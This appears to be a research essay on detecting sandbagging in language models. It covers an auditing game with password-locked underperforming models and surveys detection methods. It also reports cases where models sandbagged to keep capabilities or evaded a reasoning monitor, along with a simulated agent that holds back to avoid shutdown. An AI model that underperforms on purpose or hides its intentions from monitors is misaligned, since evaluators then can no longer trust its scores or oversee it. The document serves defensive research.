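Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B under certain conditions. One, Cedar, did this on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password, which let the red team confirm that the model still had the ability. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises where the prompt listed its tools in the usual format.

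The three honest models were meant to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was an exact copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every honest model, and support its accusations with evidence.

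| Model | Behaviour | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Probability of sandbagging, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The team's stated probabilities are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident accusations. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often such methods fail.

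Reading transcripts worked badly because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weak model. Changing the prompt worked no better, since some honest models improved as much as Cedar did. Probes trained to detect deception gave Cedar unusually high scores across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

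The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and didn't accuse any honest models. The sandbagging models in that game had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and some of their mistakes were obviously deliberate.

### Training on one correct demonstration

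In the second phase, the blue team exposed Cedar by training it on a single transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solved one task from a test. They trained Cedar on the transcript repeatedly, kept the version that improved most, and reran the whole test. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked. One example can't teach a model much science or programming, so a large improvement suggests the ability was already there.

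The blue team had no time to do this with Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the first gain overstated how much Oak had been sandbagging.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team knew to be honest, gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training mainly for removing sandbagging before a test, which lets a developer measure what a model can do without having to decide whether it was sandbagging.

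The training needs a correct solution, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. It may also work less well on models that choose to sandbag on their own. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to unlock.

### Would forecasts have helped in the game?

The blue team did not compare forecasts with scores. Cedar had learned to imitate Llama 3.1 8B on general conversation as well as mathematics, so if asked for a forecast without the password, it would probably have imitated the weaker model's forecast too. The gap between its forecast and its score would then have looked like that of an ordinary small model.

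Oak is a better candidate. Its underperformance depended on how the prompt listed its tools, so without that list it would probably have given the same forecast as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. But Oak's password restored only 13 points, which is no more than the smallest overestimate in the terminal study.

The blue team falsely accused the model Yew of sandbagging because they expected too much of it. Yew was a small model and scored like one, but its extra layers made it look large, so the team became suspicious when it did no better than the small model they trusted. An inflated self-forecast could mislead a tester in the same way.

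*Introspection Adapters* (2026) later obtained a useful signal from the sandbagging models' self-descriptions. The method adds a small set of trained weights to a model so that it reports behaviours it learned in training. With these weights, Cedar and Oak gave reports of sandbagging more often than any of the non-sandbagging models in the comparison, but they did not describe their actual behaviour, such as imitating a weaker model. Training a model to report a tendency to underperform may therefore be more promising than inferring one from its forecasts, though this evidence comes from only two sandbagging models.

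### Other ways to detect sandbagging

Adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal hidden ability. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can also raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever causes it to underperform. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, credits this idea to Tice and colleagues and notes that it requires access to the weights. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to activations instead. They judged that with great effort this might have nearly matched the results of training on one demonstration, but with false alarms.

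If adding noise to a model or training it briefly raises its score, that is stronger evidence of sandbagging than a gap between its forecast and its score, because the model has solved the tasks rather than only predicted that it could.

A sequence of scores might also reveal sandbagging. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulation in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*. An imaginary agent completes 50 tasks, each scored from 0 to 90 for dangerous ability. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise it may continue unsupervised after the test. The agent values high scores, so it does best by scoring as much as it safely can and holding back when its total nears the limit.

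Dyer and colleagues compared how likely a sequence of scores would be from this agent and from an incompetent one that scores 0 on 95% of tasks. With a limit of 500 points, the comparison distinguished the two almost perfectly. With a limit of 100 points, it was almost useless, even if the agent could expect only 100 unsupervised steps afterwards. Under a generous limit, the agent can collect points that an incompetent one rarely would, but under a strict limit it has to look incompetent from the start. The method also assumes that the tester knows the agent's strategy. As of Cacioli's April 2026 review of the field, nobody had tried it on real language models.

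Cacioli looked for signs of sandbagging in the positions of multiple-choice answers. He told three small models to sandbag on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose option E 51.2% of the time, and still did so 49.9% of the time after he moved all the options to new positions. When the correct answer was at E, its accuracy rose to 72.1%. Checking for such a preference doesn't require an estimate of the model's true ability. But the evidence comes from one small model that sandbagged crudely, and Cacioli says the rate of false alarms is unknown.

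A detector can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers meant to detect deception from numerical summaries of a model's text. The classifiers caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could also tell one model's honest text from another's.

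Lin and colleagues found a similar fault in a method that uses a trusted model to rate how suspicious an answer looks. The ratings mostly reflected whether the answer was wrong (correctness and suspicion had a correlation of −0.66). Another method, cross-context consistency, did better, catching 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms.

Both faults could affect a study of forecast gaps. If all the sandbagging models came from an overconfident family and all the honest ones from a well-calibrated family, the gap would separate them perfectly without detecting any sandbagging. Because weak models are often more overconfident, a large gap might also only mean that a model is weak.

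### Sandbagging tests before release

Developers already test for sandbagging, mostly by reading what models write. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The goals testers stated in the prompt significantly influenced this behaviour.

According to an online summary titled *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had one of its other models grade 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April 2026. The grader scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. Anthropic said in a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had found no sandbagging.

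Such monitoring may miss a model that hides its intentions. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag and avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers on dangerous knowledge. It caught nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

None of these tests appears to have compared a model's score with its own forecast. Adding the comparison would take little extra work, but a developer could interpret the result only after measuring how much forecasts and scores differ in models that are not sandbagging.

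### An experiment to settle the question

A good experiment would need models whose true ability the researchers know. They could take several base models and make three versions of each:

- an honest version, with harmless quirks like Baobab's
- a version that underperforms on some subjects unless the prompt contains a password
- a version that does the same and has also learned to forecast its reduced score

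If all three used the same base models, a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the model. The researchers could use the password to measure each sandbagging version's true success rate on every task over many attempts. The tasks should include some that no version can solve, so that undershooting is possible.

The researchers would then collect advance estimates in several settings, such as an ordinary conversation, an announced test of dangerous abilities, and a prompt that includes the password. They could also train two predictors on verified outcomes, one from harmless tasks and the other from attempts made during the announced test. The second predictor should learn the reduced success rate and show almost no gap between predicted and actual success, which would confirm that training on weak attempts hides sandbagging.

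A separate team would set the alarm's threshold using honest models, then test it on other models without knowing which were honest, and count how many of the sandbagging models it caught. The team would need to count models rather than questions, because 1,000 questions to one overconfident model provide evidence about only that model. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take about 60 honest models with no false alarms, and closely related versions of a model would provide less evidence than independent models.

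The forecasts would also have to outperform simpler methods, such as comparing the model's scores on the same questions in an ordinary conversation and during an announced test. *Propensities Please* uses a comparison of this kind. Its dangerous-capability condition includes only questions that the same model answered correctly in a plain setting. But a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will fail a second attempt 40% of the time even without sandbagging, so the researchers would need a second plain run to measure how many failures to expect by chance.

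If comparing scores works, forecasts add little on short questions. They could still be useful for tasks that take many hours, because a forecast takes very little compute compared with a second attempt. Another comparison should use an outside predictor that is given other models' results on each task. If its expected scores reveal sandbagging as well as the model's own forecasts do, self-prediction is unnecessary, and using the outside predictor leaves the suspect model no forecast to falsify.

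Models with passwords may behave differently from a model that decides to sandbag. The experiment should therefore include ordinary models whose instructions give them a reason to score low, such as a warning that success will lead to retraining. The researchers would ask these models for forecasts on the same tasks with and without the warning, and check whether the forecasts fell. They would not tell the models to change their forecasts. The models would not have to attempt the tasks, so a developer could run this part first. If models with a reason to underperform usually lowered their forecasts too, the gap between forecast and score would do little to help testers catch the models they most need to catch.
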